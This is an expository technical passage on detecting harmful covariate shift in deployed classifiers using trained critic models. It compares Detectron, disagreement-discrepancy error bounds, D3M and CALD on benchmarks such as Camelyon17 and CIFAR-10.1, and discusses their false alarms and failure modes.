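Designers can combine signals that miss different failures. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a monitor for unfamiliar scenes to a car's redundant perception. When that monitor raises an alarm, the car switches from its neural networks to a conventional method that detects objects by their geometry, so it doesn't have to wait for the networks to disagree. But each added monitor brings its own false alarms. Five monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs could together raise one on as many as 5%.

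## Does a model trained to disagree detect harmful shifts better?

Fixed channels reveal a shift only if they happen to differ on the new inputs. A monitor can instead train a new network, called a critic, to match the deployed model on in-distribution (ID) data while disagreeing with it on as many new, unlabelled inputs as possible. D-BAT and DivDis use a similar objective to find a network worth deploying, but a critic is used only as a test.

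Suppose a critic matches a tumour classifier on slides from the old hospitals but contradicts it on most slides from a new one. The training data then support at least two sets of answers for the new slides and don't show which is right. If no critic can contradict the classifier on the new slides without making errors on the old hospitals' slides, the training data largely determine the answers.

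### Training critics to raise an alarm

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns this idea into a test called Detectron. For a neural network, it works as follows.

1. Collect a small batch of new inputs and record the deployed model's answers.
2. Copy the model and continue training the copy. Reward it for correct answers on the training data and for contradicting the deployed model on the batch.
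3. Stop early if its performance on held-out ID data falls by more than 5%.
4. Remove the inputs that this critic disputes and train another critic on the rest, up to a total of five.
5. Compute the share of the batch that at least one critic disputes.
6. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of held-out ID data. Raise an alarm if the new batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of theirs.

In a batch of n inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1). With 20 inputs, disagreeing on all of them earns a total reward of 20/21, which is less than the reward of 1 for fitting a single training example. Fitting the training data therefore takes priority.

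The comparison with ordinary batches is necessary because a flexible network can memorise exceptions for almost any batch. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained critics for too long, the critics disagreed on nearly every input, whether or not it was shifted.

The table shows how often each method detected a shift at a 5% false-alarm rate. The entropy version of Detectron averages the probabilities from the deployed model and the critics, then tests whether these averages are less certain on the new batch. The fixed ensembles are ordinary networks trained with different seeds.

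| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Fixed ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 40% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Fixed ensemble, entropy | 33% | 52% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | Fixed ensemble, disagreement | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Camelyon17 | Fixed ensemble, entropy | 14% | 26% | 82% |
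| Camelyon17 | Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | Fixed ensemble, disagreement | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| Heart disease | Fixed ensemble, entropy | 13% | 32% | 64% |
| Heart disease | Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Heart disease | Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |

Critics made the largest difference on Camelyon17. The deployed model's accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at the new hospital. Disagreement within the fixed ensemble detected the shift in only 13% of batches of 50, while critics detected it in 97% of batches of 10.

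With 10 or 20 inputs from CIFAR-10.1, the fixed ensemble's entropy did almost as well as the critics. The heart-disease comparison is less controlled, because Detectron used boosted decision trees there and the fixed ensembles used small neural networks.

All three shifts lowered performance, so these results don't show whether Detectron also flags harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if some models that all do well on in-distribution data disagree with each other more often on the new data. By this definition, a shift can be harmful even when the deployed model happens to be right.

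The disputed inputs also help identify individual errors. On CIFAR-10.1, the deployed model's accuracy on the undisputed images rose as critics were added, so the images the critics disputed first tended to be ones the model had misclassified.

### From an alarm to a limit on the error

An alarm doesn't show how much accuracy the model may have lost. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a critic to put an upper limit on the error. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as

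**discrepancy = disagreement on new data − disagreement on ID data**

The true labels can play the part of one of the classifiers. A model's disagreement with them is its error, so its error on new data equals its ID error plus its discrepancy with the truth. That discrepancy is unknown, but if a critic reaches one at least as large, then

**error on new data ≤ ID error + discrepancy with the critic + sampling margin**

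The sampling margin allows for chance variation in the samples. It equals √[(n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm)], where n is the number of held-out ID inputs, m is the number of new inputs, and δ is the accepted probability that the margin is too small.

Suppose the tumour classifier misclassifies 5% of old slides, and a critic disagrees with it on 2% of old slides and 27% of new ones, a discrepancy of 25 points. With 5,000 slides of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin is 4.8 points, so the error on new slides is at most about 35%. With only 50 new slides, the margin alone would be 22 points, so limiting the error takes far more data than raising the alarm.

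The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, which can't be checked without those labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is trained to make the model look as bad as possible, while the true labels are not chosen to do so. They also cite evidence that a linear classifier on a network's features can often do well after a shift, so a linear critic should be flexible enough.

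The bound was tested on 11 image benchmarks. In the table, a critic takes as input either the deployed model's class scores or its much richer internal features. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is the label-free estimator from earlier comparisons.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
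| Critic on class scores, without the margin | 8.3 points | 76% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic on internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |

ATC's estimates are closer on average, but they are too optimistic in 70% of cases. For a safety decision, a limit that is 15 points too high but almost always holds may be more useful, although it could lead a hospital to reject a good model.

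The table leaves out networks trained to make old and new data look alike internally, because Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the bound would be less reliable for them. If a critic has a discrepancy of 0.5, checking whether it disagrees with the model is enough to distinguish old inputs from new ones with 75% accuracy. Training that removes the differences between old and new features therefore prevents a large discrepancy, even if the model is wrong. For these networks, the bound based on class scores held in only 75% of cases.

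A critic can also make the bound too loose by disagreeing on new inputs that closely resemble the old ones. *ODD* (2025) discourages disagreement where the old and new inputs overlap, which brought the bound closer to the true accuracy in tests on artificial two-dimensional data.

### A flaw in the usual training losses

Both the alarm and the bound depend on finding a critic that disagrees as much as possible. Training can't maximise the number of disagreements directly, because small changes in a network's parameters usually leave that number unchanged, so it uses a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, a critic can minimise the loss from either earlier paper without maximising the discrepancy.

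Suppose there are five classes and one kind of input is twice as common in the new data as in the old. With equal weight on old and new data, the best critic should disagree with the model on that input, because it gains two disagreements on new data for each agreement it loses on old data. But Detectron's loss rewards spreading probability evenly over the other four classes. The loss is lowest when the model's answer gets probability 1/3 and each of the others gets 1/6, so the critic still gives the same answer as the model.

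Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that only penalises probability on the model's answer:

**disagreement loss = −log(1 − probability of the model's answer)**

In the example, the critic still gives the model's answer a probability of 1/3, but it can put the remaining 2/3 on one other class and so disagree. Marchant and colleagues offer a proof that minimising their loss always maximises the discrepancy. The example seems to contradict this proof, because splitting the remaining 2/3 evenly gives the same loss and no disagreement. Minimising the new loss can produce the best critic but doesn't appear to guarantee it, so the experiments are better evidence for the loss than the proof is.

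They repeated the heart-disease test with five levels of severity instead of two classes. The new loss raised Detectron's AUC from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. With two classes, the old and new losses are equivalent, so the flaw does not affect Detectron's original results on heart disease and Camelyon17.

Training with the new loss also produced the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. A larger discrepancy raises the upper bound on the error, which makes the bound less likely to fail. With both losses, however, the bound failed more often than it should have when Marchant and colleagues set a low probability of failure.

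### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron needs the training data at every check because its critics must keep fitting that data. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for this purpose, and a small device may not have room for the training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which avoids the problem by sampling alternative answers instead of training critics.

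1. Train the network with a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each class. The average prediction over this range gives the deployed answer.
2. Take a batch of held-out ID inputs and sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers. Record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed answers, and repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. Compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

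After the first two steps, the monitor needs only the network and the recorded values.

D3M samples the answer to each input separately, whereas a critic applies one alternative rule to every input. At the setting Nguyen and colleagues used for heart disease and CIFAR-10.1, the chance that a sampled answer differs from the deployed model's answer is exactly 1 minus the model's confidence. If average confidence falls from 95% to 80%, average disagreement rises from 5% to 20%. In those tests, D3M therefore mainly detects drops in confidence, and it would miss a shift that leaves the model confidently wrong.

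The theoretical guarantees assume two classes, an unchanged labelling rule, and an ideal version that searches every classifier with an ID error no higher than a set limit. If none of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model more on the new data than on the old, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If the highest disagreement rate available on the new data exceeds the highest on the old, the ideal version will detect the shift given a large enough batch.

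However, if some of these classifiers already disagree often on the old data, a harmful shift may not raise the maximum disagreement, and collecting more inputs won't help. An accurate deployed model reduces this risk, because classifiers that are rarely wrong on the old data can't disagree on it often.

D3M detected 89%, 93% and 99% of shifted batches on Camelyon17 with batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, and 40%, 45% and 74% on CIFAR-10.1 with the same batch sizes. With batches of 200, it detected at least 99% on all three of Detectron's datasets. The results for small batches of heart-disease patients varied widely between runs.

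These figures aren't directly comparable with Detectron's. D3M had a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, while the Detectron figures that Nguyen and colleagues give match those originally published for a 5% rate. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected these shifts, and left out runs with too many false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues compared harmful and mostly harmless shifts in hospital records, using a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. When they trained it on earlier records and tested it on later ones, its performance hardly fell and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, its performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change. The later records may have differed less from the training data than the patients over 85 did, so these results don't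 show that D3M would rarely raise an alarm on a large but harmless shift.

### Measuring the cost of disagreement in tabular models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL take a set of labelled table rows as context and classify new rows without training on the task. Training a separate critic for each task would defeat their purpose. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces CALD, which briefly adjusts the last layers of the model itself. It trains those layers to correctly classify some labelled ID rows, called anchors, while contradicting the model's original answers on a batch of new rows.

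CALD then measures the loss on the anchors rather than the amount of disagreement. If the new rows resemble the anchors, changing the answers on the new rows tends to spoil the answers on the anchors, so the loss stays high. Changing the answers on unfamiliar rows interferes less with the anchors, and the loss drops. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low.

The table shows how often CALD raised an alarm on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 examples. For images and text, the examples hold features from other pretrained models. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points. The last seven shifts in the table are harmful by this definition.

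| Dataset | Accuracy lost (points) | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | −9.4 (a gain) | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | −2.3 (a gain) | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | 2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables | 3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | 4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA | 4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments | 7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
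| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS | 27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |

With TabICL, CALD detected an average of 95% of harmful batches but also raised alarms on 43% of harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it has the best balance between detection and false alarms of the methods they tested. But a plain confidence score did almost as well, detecting 95% of harmful batches and raising alarms on 55% of harmless ones. The difference comes entirely from Adult Income, where accuracy rose and the confidence score always raised an alarm. Without that dataset, the false-alarm rates are 50% for CALD and 48% for the confidence score.

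Some of the false alarms are debatable, because Bank Marketing fell just below the cut-off for harm. Others occur because CALD responds to changes anywhere in the data, whereas a covariate shift changes accuracy only by making the inputs that the model misclassifies more or less common. For example, CALD may raise an alarm when a bank's new customers are unusual but easy to classify.

With fixed settings, the false-alarm rate on unshifted data is provably at most about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover harmless shifts. It also doesn't cover the results in the table, because Nguyen and colleagues used shifted data to choose the learning rate for each dataset. However, a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection.

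### When a critic fails

Like fixed channels, a critic can't detect pure concept shift, where the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs doesn't. The discrepancy is zero, so Rosenfeld and Garg's upper bound on error stays at the ID error plus the sampling margin, even if half of the model's answers are now wrong.

Ginsberg and colleagues use two classes separated by a curve to show how the type of critic affects detection. Straight-line critics can't disagree with the model on either of two shifted groups of points. Quadratic critics, which match the true curve, disagree only on the distant group, and more flexible critics disagree on the nearby group as well. Critics that are too simple therefore miss harmful shifts, and those that are too flexible flag small changes as harmful.

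Rosenfeld and Garg found the same trade-off when they restricted the features available to the critic. The limit on the error became tighter but eventually stopped holding. Critics with too few features also took longer to learn to agree with the model on in-distribution data, which provides a partial warning without labels.

Preparing Detectron for one batch size can require training 500 critics, five for each of 100 ordinary batches, and each later check can require five more. D3M does most of its computation in advance, which Nguyen and colleagues report took less than an hour on Camelyon17, not counting the search for good settings.

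**Delay.** The car approaching a stop sign in the previous section would have about two seconds to collect a batch and train critics. Consecutive video frames are also so similar that a critic could easily distinguish them from other frames and disagree on all of them, even on a familiar road. If the ordinary batches consisted of random frames from many trips, almost any stretch of road would look like a shift, so the designer would have to calibrate the test on consecutive frames too.

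Repeated checks add false alarms, as they do for fixed channels, and Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy needs some labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes an alternative by Amoukou and colleagues that monitors a stream of inputs with a model trained to estimate the error.

### Adding a critic to redundant channels

A critic is most valuable when a shift leads all the fixed channels to the same wrong answer. If the channels share a shortcut, another channel trained with a new seed will probably learn it too, but training rewards a critic for finding a different rule that fits the training data. If critics can suddenly dispute many of the answers the channels agree on, the designer gets a warning that comparing the channels could not give.

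The critic must have access to the evidence that the channels ignore, so its features can't come from an encoder that removes that evidence. In Khan and Šiljak's robot experiment, the features contained some evidence of the slippery floor. A critic might have used it, but Detectron covers only classification, and the robot's predictors output numbers rather than classes.

The Camelyon17 results are the best evidence for adding a critic, since critics detected a harmful shift that disagreement within a fixed ensemble mostly missed. But Ginsberg and colleagues didn't measure how often the ensemble's members failed together, so it isn't clear how many undetected joint failures the critics would have exposed.

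In practice, a system could compare its channels' outputs on every input while critics run in the background on batches from a hospital or a fleet of cars. The critics should test the system's combined answer but not vote on it, because training rewards them for contradicting that answer even when it is right. After an alarm, experts could label the disputed inputs first to look for a common cause. They would also need to label a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the disputed inputs alone would likely make it look too high.
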